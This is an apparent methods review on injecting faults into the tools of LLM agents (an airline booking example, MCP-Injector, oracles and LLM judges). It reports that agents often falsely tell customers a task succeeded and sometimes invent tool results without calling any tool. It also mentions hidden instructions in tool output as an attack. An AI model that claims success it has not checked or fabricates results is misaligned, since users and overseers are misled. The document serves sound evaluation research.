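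How long a fault lasts determines whether an agent can correct for it. Kraishan's faults occurred only once, so an agent could succeed by retrying the call. In ChaosLLM the fault lasted for the whole run, so retrying could not get a good response from the tool. The best an agent could do was find another route or admit that it had no reliable answer. A low recovery rate in the second kind of test may be due more to the fault than to the agent.

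### When two clean runs differ

The OpenStack script made the same requests every time, so the team could reasonably blame the planted bug when a state check failed. An agent may fail a task on one clean run and complete it on the next, because models usually choose their words partly at random and a small difference in wording can lead to a different tool call. In Kraishan's experiment, two clean runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. One reference run is therefore not enough to show that the fault caused a failure.

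The tester must add more clean runs and compare failure rates across many of them. Gurram paired each faulted run with a clean run of the same task by the same model, which gave 1,085 pairs. In 286 pairs only the faulted run was wrong, so it is tempting to conclude that the fault spoiled 26% of the runs. But in 47 pairs only the clean run was wrong, and a wrong argument is unlikely to have made those answers right. The estimated effect is the difference between the two error rates:

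(286 − 47) / 1,085 = 22.0 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from 18.4 to 25.5 points. The 47 reversed pairs occurred even though Gurram had set the models' randomness to zero, so the comparison is still needed at that setting.

As another precaution, He and colleagues injected a fault only if the same model had first solved the task without one. This excludes tasks that are too hard for the model, but a model that solved a task once may still fail it by chance the next time, even without a fault.

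Xu eliminated variation from the models by recording 96 model responses and replaying them in every trial. Each version of the software around the model received identical requests, and Xu could run 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems without calling a model again. This method works well for testing whether that software carries out an action twice when a crash interrupts it. It can't show whether a model would have noticed the fault, because a recorded response is the same whatever the tool returns.

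## Choosing the fault and delivering it to the agent

The OpenStack team planted bugs that a programmer could plausibly have written. To test an agent, the tester needs a response that a real tool could plausibly have returned. This catalogue combines fault types from several published experiments, with an example of each for the airline's agent:

| | Fault | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
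| Loud | Timeout | "No response within 60 seconds" |
| Loud | Refusal | "Access denied" |
| Loud | Missing tool | "Tool not found" |
| Loud | Renamed parameter | "Unknown argument: flight_number" |
| Silent | Altered value | A change fee of $112, when the real fee is $80 |
| Silent | Partial list | Three of Thursday's five flights |
| Silent | Stale record | Last week's seat count, presented as current |
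| Silent | Empty success | "OK" and an empty list, although there are five flights |
| Silent | Suppressed write | "Success", although the database still holds the old flight |

Two of the silent faults closely match bug types that Cotroneo and colleagues injected. An altered value in a tool response is like a wrong return value inside OpenStack, and a suppressed write is like a missing function call, because the code that should have changed the record never runs. The other bug types match less closely. A missing parameter could make a search tool ignore a filter and return the wrong list, and a missing exception handler would most likely cause a loud error. The catalogue has no good equivalent of a wrong parameter value, which might make the tool change someone else's reservation.

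The error message for a loud fault should match how long the fault lasts. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses separate lists of messages for temporary and lasting faults. A temporary fault might return "Service Temporarily Unavailable", and a lasting one "Tool Permanently Removed". An agent that reads the second message has no reason to try again, so if the tester pairs that message with a fault that disappears after one call, the agent will score badly for believing it.

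Labels are not reliable either. Kraishan uses "schema drift" for a loud fault in which the injector rejects the call as if a parameter had been renamed. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) uses the same label for a mismatched field in the response, which can occur without an error message. *AgentCheck* also includes attacks, such as hidden instructions in a tool's output. These belong to security testing and are not in the catalogue above.

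Silent faults vary greatly in how easily an agent can detect them from the response alone. Zhu and colleagues used some that are obviously wrong, such as a negative stock count or an answer on a different subject. Mazumder and Lia replaced India's current population with the 2011 census figure but left the year in the response, so an agent that read the whole response could see that the figure was old. Nothing about a change fee of $112 looks wrong, so the agent can discover the error only by consulting another source. These are different tests, and an agent's score on one does little to predict its score on the others.

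A tester who has also built a detector for bad responses may choose faults it catches easily, even unintentionally. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tried to prevent this when they added eight new fault types to their tests. The person who wrote the new faults did not see the detector's rules and worked from failures that Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, had documented in a working agent system. The detector had flagged 79.6% of the silent faults in an existing benchmark, but only about 46% of the new ones.

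### A fault mix taken from bug reports

A catalogue lists what can go wrong, but not how often. Iannillo and colleagues estimated fault frequencies for MCP tools from public discussions on GitHub and built the results into their injector, MCP-Injector. They collected up to 200 recent issues and proposed code changes from each of 1,774 repositories of MCP servers. After filtering out duplicates, build problems and threads in other languages, they had 57,240 threads.

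GPT-4o sorted the threads by the kind of failure they described and how long it lasted. Two researchers also labelled a sample of 117 threads independently. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for the kind of failure and 0.80 for its duration (1 is perfect agreement).

Most of the threads (42,411) described no failure at all. Once the team had also set aside the unclear cases, 13,824 threads remained, and the fault mix rests on these:

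| Kind of failure | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 13.7% |
| Hang (no response) | 963 | 167 | 4 | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | 511 | 47 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | 157 | 51 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | 177 | 15 | 0 | 1.4% |

The weight of each combination is its share of the 13,824 threads. For an explicit error that occurs on every call, the sum is:

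9,075 / 13,824 = 65.6%

So when MCP-Injector picks a fault at random, it picks this one about two times in three.

Iannillo and colleagues put the share of silent content faults at 19.1%, counting incorrect output, invalid output and minor mistakes. This definition of "silent" is generous because a check against the tool's output schema would catch invalid output, which is data of the wrong type, such as a number where text belongs. Without invalid output, the share is 15.1%.

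The injected incorrect output is also cruder than its name suggests. MCP-Injector replaces roughly a third of the words in the response with random values of the same type. The agent receives no error message, but plenty of other signs show that something is wrong. To simulate a minor mistake, MCP-Injector changes single characters in about 8% of the words, which is closer to the fee of $112.

The weights reflect the failures people report on GitHub, not all the failures that occur. Someone whose booking tool fails for ten seconds will usually just try again, while someone whose tool never works will open an issue. This probably explains much of why 91.3% of the reported failures were permanent and only 0.75% transient. Iannillo and colleagues accept that issue reports over-represent lasting faults and call their mix a stress profile. They cite a study of NASA space missions in which 61.4%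 of 520 software faults were of a kind that reliably recurs under the same conditions. This supports weighting the mix towards permanent faults, but 61.4% is far below 91.3%.

The mix also omits schema drift, truncated responses and partial results, for which MCP-Injector has no operator, so a tester who wants the partial list from the catalogue has to add it. The repositories are all open source and date from September 2025, so a company that records its own tool failures would do better to calculate the weights from those records.

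### How long the fault lasts and how often it strikes

MCP-Injector has three settings for persistence, which is how long a fault lasts. A permanent fault fires on every matching call once the injector has selected it. A transient fault fires on one call and then clears. An intermittent fault stays active for several calls and fires on some of them at random.

Kaynar and colleagues set a separate rule for each of their nine fault types. After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, each retry had a 50% chance of success. A refusal, a missing file or a corrupted response persisted no matter how often the agent retried.

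With a silent fault, persistence also affects whether the agent can find the error by repeating the request. If the fee is wrong only once, a second request returns the correct $80 and reveals the discrepancy. If the tool returns $112 every time, the agent needs a different source to find the error. Some injectors make a new random change on each call, so the agent might see $112 and then $61. That conflict is a strong clue that a real stale cache would not provide. For a permanent silent fault, the tester should therefore save the first corrupted response and return it whenever the agent repeats the request.

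MCP-Injector shows how easily a schedule can depart from its design. The chance that an intermittent fault fires on a given call comes from the GitHub counts. For explicit errors it is:

0.3 × 669 / 9,075 = 2.2%

On each later call, the injector has a 0.3 chance, which the team chose by hand, of dropping the fault and selecting a new one. It therefore keeps each fault for about 4.3 calls on average. An intermittent error has a 2.2% chance of firing on each call, so it can be expected to fire only about 0.1 times before the injector drops it. The team had designed the formula for a tool that alternates between faulty and healthy periods, but the finished program used the numbers differently. Of the 1,905 faults that fired in the experiment, six were intermittent and three were transient. The large drop in task scores that Iannillo and colleagues measured is therefore evidence almost entirely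 about permanent faults.

Another approach is to give every tool call a fixed chance of failing. *ReliabilityBench* defines four levels of fault intensity, written λ:

| Level | Share of tool calls that fail |
|---|---|
| λ = 0 | None |
| λ = 0.1 | 5–10% |
| λ = 0.2 | 15–20% |
| λ = 0.3 | 25–30% |

Gupta ran the experiments only at λ = 0 and λ = 0.2, so the other two levels are untested. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) extends a similar scale to 0.5 and treats anything above 0.3 as high stress.

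Injecting faults with a fixed probability per call exposes longer tasks to more faults. If each call fails with probability p, the chance of at least one fault in a run of n calls is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.2, this is 36% for two calls and 67% for five. In *ReliabilityBench*, the scheduling tasks took about two calls on average and the travel tasks about five, so an agent may do worse on travel under faults only because it encountered more of them. This method is suitable for testing how an agent copes with a generally unreliable service, but injecting one fault per run is better for comparing fault types.

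### A realistic mix or mostly silent faults

A realistic mix of faults works for estimating how often an agent will fail in service, or for choosing between two agents on that basis, but it is a poor way to look for silent failures. Minor mistakes make up 1.4% of the MCP-Injector mix, so an experiment with 450 faulted runs would include about six of them. Small, plausible errors were the most damaging faults in ChaosLLM, but six runs would hardly be enough to show their effect.

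Another reason to inject more silent faults than the GitHub figures suggest is that people can't report failures they haven't noticed. Wu studied a personal-assistant agent that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated check still passed. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In about 70% of cases, a person discovered the failure by reading the output and seeing that it was wrong.

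Wu's study covers one system, was written by the person who runs it, and includes only failures with a silent phase, so it can't show what share of all failures is silent. It does show that silent failures can remain hidden for weeks despite more than 4,000 automated tests. An issue tracker would have no record of them during that time.

A tester can oversample silent faults and still estimate performance under a realistic mix, by multiplying each fault type's failure rate by its weight and adding the results. Suppose that half of the runs use silent faults, and that the agent fails silently in 40% of these and in 5% of the others. The plain average is 22.5%. With the 19.1% weight from MCP-Injector, the estimate becomes:

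0.191 × 40% + 0.809 × 5% = 11.7%

The tester should publish the separate rates too, since anyone who distrusts the GitHub weights can then substitute their own.

### A proxy between the agent and its tools

The usual way to deliver the fault is through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the tool server and passes messages in both directions. To the agent, MCP-Injector looks like an MCP server. To the real server, it looks like an MCP client. Neither side needs any changes. Each tool call goes through four stages:

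1. **Observe.** The proxy reads the tool's name and arguments, for example a request to move a certain reservation to Thursday.
2. **Decide.** It checks whether this call should receive a fault, given the fault mix, the persistence schedule and the random seed.
3. **Act.** It passes the call to the real server and returns the true response, an altered one or a late one. For an explicit error or a hang, it need not contact the server at all.
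4. **Record.** It writes an entry in a log that the agent can't see.

The tester must make sure that the proxy itself does not affect the agent. MCP-Injector can pass calls through the proxy without injecting a fault, and Iannillo and colleagues compared these runs with runs that had no proxy. None of their 18 comparisons of task scores showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. One combination of agent and model came close, with scores 0.27 to 0.45 points lower out of ten, so the proxy may have slightly affected that combination. The proxy added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to each call.

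MCP-Injector also attaches a header to every injected response so that logging software can distinguish false responses from real ones. This is a sensible way to keep people from mistaking a test for a real outage, but the tester should confirm that the header never reaches the model's context, because an agent that can read that a response was injected is being tested under different conditions.

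Some faults don't need a proxy. Three of the nine fault types in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues came from the environment. To produce a refusal, for instance, they removed the permissions on a real file before the run, so the operating system rejected any attempt to read it. This kind of fault is consistent across tools, so the agent can't open the file by switching to another one. If a proxy alters only the first tool's response, a second tool may still work, which would make the fault easier to get around than a real permissions problem.

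### A fault that fires once

The simplest useful test changes a single tool response and leaves everything else alone. The pseudocode below does this for an altered value or a partial list:

```
for each task and repetition:
    restore the records, the agent's memory and its context
    rng  = random generator with seed (task, repetition)
    done = false
    run the agent, sending every tool call to handle(call)
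    save the log and the final records

handle(call):
    real = result of running the call on the real tool
    sent = real
    if not done and call matches the target:
        sent = corrupt(real, rng)
        done = (sent is different from real)
    write call, real, sent and done to the log
    return sent

corrupt(value, rng):
    number: raise or lower it by 20 to 60 percent
    list:   remove one element
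    record: corrupt one field, but never an identifier
    text:   swap in another valid value for that field
    empty:  leave it unchanged
```

The corruption preserves data types, so a number remains a number and a list remains a list. For example, an $80 fee raised by 40% becomes $112. The percentages and the removal of a list element come from Kraishan's injector. Identifiers must stay unchanged because a false reservation number would make the next call fail with "reservation not found", turning the silent fault into a loud one. He et al. likewise required their faults to leave identifiers and the response format valid.

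The fault in this version stays armed until it has changed a result. If the first matching call returns an empty list, there is nothing to corrupt, so the injector waits for the next matching call. Kraishan instead returned placeholder text when the real result was empty, which happened in only two of the 374 altered-value runs analysed.

A fault can target a tool, a tool with certain arguments, or any call after a certain point. Kaynar and colleagues specified the tool's name and, optionally, text that its arguments had to contain, so that the fault struck at the same point for every model. Kraishan aimed for the middle of each task but measured it in user messages, and each task had only a few. The typical fault therefore struck at the third tool call, in tasks whose model solutions typically took seven. Timeouts and altered values typically struck at the second call. Missing tools and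 renamed parameters typically struck at the fifth, because the injector had to wait for the agent to use a particular tool. Comparing a timeout with a missing tool therefore partly means comparing an early fault with a late one.

Zhu and colleagues wrote a false response for each task in advance instead of corrupting the real result. They returned the same response to every model, which removes one source of variation. But a prepared response may not fit the agent's request. If the agent asks about Friday's flights and the prepared response lists Thursday's, the agent may spot the mismatch and miss the error that the tester meant to study.

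The seed makes the injector's random choices repeatable, but the model's output can still vary, so the tester still needs several runs. If an injector draws random numbers on every call and uses a single seed for the whole run, one extra call by the agent shifts every later draw. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* avoids this by deriving a new seed for each step from the task, the method under test, the trial, the recovery attempt, the step number and the fault level. Leaving the method out of the seed is probably better for comparing two agents, because both then get the same fault at the same step.

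Injectors have bugs like any other program. Before collecting data, Kraishan ran a self-test on every task to confirm that:

- clean runs received no fault
- each fault fired exactly once, at or after its intended step
- corrupted values kept their type, and the stored records did not change
- the same inputs produced the same fault

Panthi and Abdelfattah discovered after an early run of their experiment that it had placed faults imprecisely. They discarded the run, amended the protocol and started again, and disclosed that they had already seen the first results. For the faults in this part of their study, they logged each response the agent received and the fields the injector had changed. Anyone looking for imprecisely placed faults would need this record.

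### False readings and missing writes

The pseudocode runs the real tool every time and alters only what the agent reads. Three of the four faults that He and colleagues used work this way. One moved a trip's return date earlier, one changed the category of a payment, and one replaced the option a customer had chosen for an item. The stored records stayed correct, so any harm came from the agent acting on false information.

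Their remaining fault is the suppressed booking update. The agent believes it has updated the reservation, but the record has not changed, and the customer's request remains unfulfilled until somebody repeats the update. The tools that read the reservation must still return the actual record, or the agent could not discover the problem.

A suppressed write is harder to build because the tester has to supply an acknowledgement for a write that did not happen. The false tool must still reject invalid requests, as the version by He and colleagues does. If it returned "success" for a flight that doesn't exist, an alert agent could detect the fault from a clue that a real lost update wouldn't give. Many tools also return the updated record with the acknowledgement, so the false versions of those tools must do the same. The tester can meet both requirements by running the update on a temporary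 copy of the database, sending the agent the resulting response, and then deleting the copy.

The tester also needs a rule for deciding whether a repeated attempt is the same request, such as when the agent finds the old flight and sends the update again. He and colleagues compare the reservation, the flights, the cabin and the payment method. They treat a repeat as the same request only if no other write has changed the relevant part of the reservation in between. The rule matters because a later reading of the reservation refutes the false "success" only if it still reflects the update that the injector suppressed.

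In all their tests, Panthi and Abdelfattah altered only what the agent reads, because the injector then never touches the stored records and the final check can compare those records directly with the correct outcome. But such an injector can't produce a lost update. If it corrupts the response to a write, the update still goes through and the agent receives a false account of it. An agent that rightly distrusts the response may then duplicate the update, for example by repeating a payment that has already gone through.

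With loud faults, it also matters whether the proxy passed on the call. If the proxy returns a timeout without passing on the call, the booking has not changed and the agent should try again. If it passes on the call and then returns a timeout, the booking has changed, and trying again may charge the customer twice. The two error messages can be identical, so a report that describes the fault only as a "timeout" on a write doesn't show which case occurred or how the agent should have responded.

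### Whether the fault took effect

Published rates of activation range from about 70% to 100%:

| Study | Fault | Runs or scenarios in which it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mazumder and Lia | 12 types | 120 of 120 scenarios |
| He and colleagues | Three altered readings and a suppressed write | 1,189 of 1,191 |
| Kraishan | Timeout | 99% of 384 |
| Kraishan | Altered value | 97% of 384 |
| Iannillo and colleagues | MCP-Injector's mix | 395 of 450 (87.8%) |
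| Kraishan | Renamed parameter | 74% of 384 |
| Kraishan | Missing tool | 71% of 384 |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Partial result | 223 of the 307 in which it fired (72.6%) |

The low rates have different causes. Kraishan's missing-tool and renamed-parameter faults took effect only if the agent called one particular tool. MCP-Injector's faults could affect any tool, but 55 runs received none. In 29 of those runs, the agent called no tool. In the other 26, the fault schedule was responsible, because the injector had selected an intermittent fault that never fired.

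Kaynar and colleagues' partial-result fault had no effect when the tool returned a single row, an error message, or a web response with no numbers to alter.

*ReliabilityBench* may have a larger gap. At λ = 0.2, Gupta counted 47 faults for one agent design and 52 for the other. If those counts cover all 120 runs of each design with a given model, more than half of the runs had no counted fault. The small drop in success that Gupta measured at this level would then understate how much a fault harms a run that has one.

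Good design can prevent some of these gaps. Many of Zhu and colleagues' tasks can be solved with any of several equivalent tools. The injector applies the fault to whichever of these the agent calls first and leaves the others working. The agent therefore can't avoid the fault by happening to choose a different tool, and it always has another way to reach the answer. Zhu and colleagues still calculate recovery only over runs in which the fault occurred, because an agent may never reach the relevant step.

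Activation doesn't guarantee that the fault mattered. An injector that corrupts a random field may change the aircraft type when the customer asked only about the departure time. The log then shows an altered response, but the agent can answer correctly without detecting the fault. On OpenStack, too, many of the planted bugs caused no visible failure. He and colleagues dealt with this by checking before the experiment that each altered fact was relevant to its task. For the fault that changed an item's option, they went through 84 candidates to find 30 that met all their conditions.

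For each fault type, a report should therefore state the number of runs planned, the number in which the fault fired, the number in which it changed the response, and whether the task depended on what changed. It should also give the mix of faults that agents received, because this can differ from the mix the tester specified. Permanent incorrect output had a weight of 12.5% in MCP-Injector's profile but made up 28.9% of the faults that fired. Part of the difference was chance, as the injector selected this fault type in 74 runs when the weights implied about 53. The rest arose because agents kept calling tools that returned wrong data without an error. Runs with permanent incorrect output averaged 7.5 faults, compared with 4.2 for runs with permanent explicit errors.

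## Judging whether a failure was silent

Once the log confirms that a fault took effect, the tester has to decide how the run turned out. Many benchmarks reduce this to a single score, which is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. A false "success" from the airline's update tool can lead to at least four outcomes, which such a score separates badly:

| Outcome | What the agent does after the false "success" | Score |
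|---|---|---|
| Masked fault | Reads the reservation, finds the old flight, repeats the update, then tells the customer that the flight has changed | 1 |
| Late discovery | Tells the customer that the flight has changed, then finds the old flight and repeats the update | 1 |
| Honest failure | Finds the old flight, cannot change it, and tells the customer so | 0 |
| Silent failure | Tells the customer that the flight has changed, and stops | 0 |

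An honest failure and a silent failure both score 0, but the customer can phone the airline after an honest failure, while a silent one may lead them to turn up at the airport on the wrong day.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim success in runs they have failed. It used runs without injected faults from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with the agent claiming to have done what the customer wanted. In 753 (44%), the agent admitted that it had not or handed the customer to a person, and the other 361 were ambiguous. The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so two agents with the same success rate could pose very different risks.

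### Four outcomes from three observations

A tester can sort the runs with three observations:

- **The true final state.** Are the records, including any emails the agent sent, as the request requires?
- **The values in the answer.** Did the agent tell the user anything that was false at the time?
- **The report.** Did the agent tell the user that something had gone wrong?

The second observation covers every message to the user, not only the last. Together, the observations determine the outcome:

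| Did the agent tell the user anything false? | How the run ended | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No | The records are right and the answer is complete | Masked fault |
| No | The task is unfinished or a record is wrong, and the agent reported this | Honest failure |
| No | The task is unfinished or a record is wrong, and the agent did not report it | Silent failure |
| Yes | The agent withdrew the false statement or made it true | Late discovery |
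| Yes | The statement is still false and the agent did not withdraw it | Silent failure |

A run is a silent failure if any false statement or unreported wrong record remains at the end, even if the agent corrected other errors. A silent failure is usually a confident wrong answer. On the five-class scale used for OpenStack, an honest failure is closest to Abort, and a late discovery is closest to Hindering.

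A failure counts as reported only if the agent tells the user about the actual problem. A doubt that appears only in the model's private reasoning does not help the user, and neither does an apology for a slow system. If the agent discovers the problem late, the tester should also note whether it repaired the records.

Some runs end with no answer, for example because the agent used up its permitted steps. Kaynar and colleagues count these as honest failures. This is reasonable when a person is waiting for a reply and can see that none has come, but less so for a scheduled job whose output nobody expects at a particular time. Reporting empty answers separately lets readers decide how to classify them.

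A fault may also be masked by luck. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline run that earned full marks on τ²-bench because the final database and the agent's last message were both correct. However, the agent never reread the records after a cancellation to confirm that it had gone through. If the cancellation had failed without an error, the same behaviour would have produced a silent failure.

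*AgentEval* (2026) uses three verdicts because the evidence from some runs is inconclusive: the agent met every requirement, the agent violated one, or the available facts establish neither. A proven violation still counts if an unrelated fact is missing. A run cut short by an outage at the model's provider gets none of these verdicts, because the measurement failed.

### What each oracle misses

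Each of the three observations needs an oracle. Four types are in common use:

| Oracle | What it examines | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state comparison | The records at the end of the run | False statements to the user |
| Value check | Figures and claims in the answer, against correct tool data | False promises that contain no checkable value |
| Coding the agent's words | Whether the agent mentioned a problem | Whether the agent's claims are true |
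| LLM judge | Whatever text the tester supplies | Facts that are not in that text |

Comparing final states is the method most similar to the state checks on OpenStack. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, compares the database at the end of each run with a prepared correct copy and lists the fields that differ. The agent may take any steps that lead to the right result.

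This check can't detect what the user was told. If the database is correct, the run counts as a full success even when the customer was misinformed. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that 27% to 78% of reported successes on an earlier version of τ²-bench, depending on the model and the type of task, involved at least one violation, such as an invented rule or price. This limitation matters most for faults that alter only what the agent reads. After Kraishan corrupted a tool's response, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a clean run, only slightly below the 63.3% agreement between two clean runs. A tester who looked only at the records would conclude that the corrupted values did almost no harm.

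A comparison of records can also pass an agent that did nothing. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts read the full traces of 496 runs from four tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92. In one run, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without starting a return. The run passed because the expected database was also unchanged. A tester could make the same mistake by running the reference solution while the fault that suppresses a write is still on, then saving the result as the correct state.

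A value check can fail a correct answer if the expected value is wrong. In another run from the audit, a customer cancelled some flights and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708. The run was marked as a failure because the check looked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

The comparison must also use the correct data, which may differ from what the agent received. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Every number in its calculation came from a tool response, so a check that only traced the answer to those responses would have passed it. Fault injection makes this mistake easy to avoid because the injector logs both the real response and the altered one.

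Neither method shows whether the agent reported a problem, which requires interpreting what it wrote. Kraishan had a language model classify the agent's reaction from one tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, without telling the model whether the run contained a fault. With three categories (no reaction, acknowledgement, and noticing something odd but explaining it away), the model's labels agreed poorly with a human coder's (kappa = 0.47). Kappa rose to 0.69 when Kraishan reduced the question to whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

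Even the simpler question needs a baseline, because agents appeared to report a problem in 26.8% of clean runs in which the call had succeeded. A raw count of reports after a fault would therefore overstate how often agents detected it. The method also treats an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it the same as one that never noticed. This is right for the four outcomes, because the user is equally uninformed in both cases.

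### One experiment, three oracles

The choice of oracle can change an experiment's apparent result. Gurram scored the same runs in three ways and found a large harmful effect with one, almost no effect with another, and a small apparent benefit with the third.

The agents answered questions and carried out requests using simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Each task came with a reference text, but the texts described the task instead of giving the answer. "Weather analysis for Mumbai" and "Event deleted" are typical. Two of the oracles relied on them:

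- **A substring match** accepted an answer that contained the opening characters of the reference, or one of its first few longer words.
- **Three LLM judges** compared the answer with the reference, and the majority decided.

The third was a validator, a program that used neither the reference texts nor a language model. It worked out from the request which calls the agent should have made. Apart from a shared calendar, the simulated tools always returned the same data for the same arguments, so the validator could also recompute the correct response. It had four components:

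| Component | What the run must satisfy | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent ran every required call, in any required order | It described London's weather without calling the weather tool |
| Parameters | The calls ran with the correct arguments | The weather tool received "Manchester" instead of "London" |
| State | The changes to the records match the request exactly | The agent booked an appointment twice |
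| Answer | Every required value is present, and every value given matches the correct data | The agent gave Manchester's temperature as London's |

A run was correct only if it passed all of them, although the state check applied only to tasks that changed a record.

The injector changed one argument in the first tool call to a valid but wrong value, for example by moving a date by 180 days. This fault resembled the wrong parameter values that Cotroneo and colleagues planted in OpenStack. The injector made the change after the model had written the call but before the call ran, so the agent could not reject the altered argument. It could only notice that the response was about the wrong thing and repeat the call.

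The three oracles gave these error rates for Gurram's 1,085 matched pairs of clean and faulted runs:

| Oracle | Errors without the fault | Errors with the fault | Change, in points (95% interval) | Change where the altered call ran cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 (18.4 to 25.5) | +44.7 |
| Three LLM judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 (−0.2 to 5.6) | +9.6 |
| Substring match | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 (−6.0 to −0.4) | −9.6 |

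The substring match failed because an answer about the wrong city still contains words like "weather". The LLM judges marked most answers wrong with or without the fault, so few answers could change from correct to wrong when the fault was injected. The judges also had no access to the temperature the tool should have returned. For one model, DeepSeek-V3, the error rate measured by the judges was 6.3 points lower with the fault, while the rate measured by the validator was 32.6 points higher.

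The last column covers the 376 pairs in which the faulted run made at least one call and no call was invalid. According to the validator, the error rate in these pairs rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Of the 277 tasks that agents had solved without the fault, they got 186 wrong with it. This increase is probably closer to the effect of a wrong argument that reaches a tool. But Gurram selected these pairs by what happened after the injection, and they over-represent agents that handle tools well, so the increase is not a clean causal estimate.

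The validator's main result is also a single score that merges honest and silent failures, so the 22-point rise in errors does not measure silent failures alone. Of the 286 pairs in which only the faulted run was wrong, 39 ended with the agent declining to answer or act, which would usually be an honest failure. In about 170, the agent gave values or claimed actions that the correct data did not support.

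A run automatically fails the parameter check unless the agent repeats the altered call correctly. In 22 of the 286 pairs, this requirement decided the result, and the answer itself passed. Excluding those pairs would reduce the effect to roughly 20 points, so this requirement does not explain the gap between the oracles.

### Answers without a tool call

The choice of oracle mattered even more because of a flaw that let Gemini 2.0 Flash answer without running its tool calls. The flaw affected any model that wrote a tool request and a final answer together. The answer then contained whatever tool result the model had predicted.

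Among the commercial models' faulted runs, 469 had no tool call, and in 462 of those the model had written both parts at once. Across the 13 models Gurram examined for this behaviour, agents reported results without receiving any tool output in 0% to 42.5% of runs. These figures are minimums because the rule that identified such runs missed about a third of the cases an LLM judge flagged.

On clean runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 63.4% of tasks right by the substring match and 5.6% by the validator. Its invented answers passed the substring match because they only had to name the right city or event. The two oracles ranked the seven models in almost unrelated orders.

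The rates depend on both the model and the program. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs here, but in 93.5% when it used a standard function-calling interface. Whether the tools are simulated seems to matter less. In a separate trial of 320 paired runs, four OpenAI models invented results about as often with real tools (11.6%) as with simulated ones (13.8%).

### How far to trust the validator

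Gurram compared the validator with the majority verdict of three people on 85 runs and found only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.53. The people agreed with one another far more closely, but they had judged the answers against the same vague reference texts that the LLM judges used.

Gurram then checked all 18 disagreements against the correct tool data. The data supported the validator in 16 cases and the human raters in none, and two cases were unclear. In eight cases, the agent had described a plausible result without calling any tool. In another four, it had rightly refused a request, such as one to book an occupied slot, but the raters had marked it wrong because the reference assumed that the booking had gone ahead. Raters can evidently agree with each other and still be wrong if they all lack the same fact.

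The stored reference solutions contradicted the request in 360 of 945 tasks, often because the task generator had picked a new random product or date after writing the request. Gurram therefore derived the correct calls from the request. Using the stored solutions would have lowered measured accuracy on clean runs from 46.8% to 27.5%, whereas none of 20 smaller changes to the validator's rules changed it by more than 2.7 percentage points.

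This is one study by one author, who wrote the validator while inspecting some of the data it would score and also settled its disagreements with the human verdicts. The tools were small simulators, and many calls were invalid because the program did not show the models which arguments each tool accepted. The seven models in the paired test, which include GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are old by late 2026 standards. A current model with a better interface might well notice the wrong response more often, so the 22 points may not apply to other agents. The comparison between oracles is more likely to apply, because a reference text that lacks the correct temperature will mislead a judge whichever model wrote the answer.

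### When an LLM judge is reliable

Gurram's judges had an unusually hard job, and Kaynar and colleagues show how much easier judging is with the correct answer in hand. They first asked two language models to sort 216 runs into categories of behaviour, such as drifting from the goal, retrying in a loop or fabricating a result. The models assigned the same category to only 67% of runs (kappa 0.58). The researchers then supplied the correct answer and asked the models whether each agent's answer was correct, fabricated or an honest failure. On the same runs, agreement rose to 94% (kappa 0.91).

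These figures show that the judges were consistent, but consistent judges can still be wrong, as Gurram's human annotators demonstrated. Both judges also came from Anthropic and could share blind spots. Still, comparing an answer with a known value leaves far less room for interpretation than naming a pattern of behaviour. This is also true for human reviewers. In a study by He and colleagues, three reviewers received a precise description of each fault and of the evidence that would refute it, and they agreed almost perfectly on whether the agent had adopted the falsehood (kappa = 0.97).

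Judges do much worse when they have to infer from a conversation whether an action happened. Advani tested five language models with five prompts on runs that had either succeeded or ended in a false claim of success. No combination of model and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help, presumably because it describes what should be in the database and not what is there.

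Confident language seems to have been the cause. The judges rated runs that ended with phrases such as "successfully updated" as more complete, regardless of what had happened. They also found honest failures more suspicious than false claims of success, a bias that tends to hide the silent failures a tester is looking for. A simple statistical classifier that used word frequencies reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen before, although it needed labelled examples and did worse when moved between the airline and the shop.

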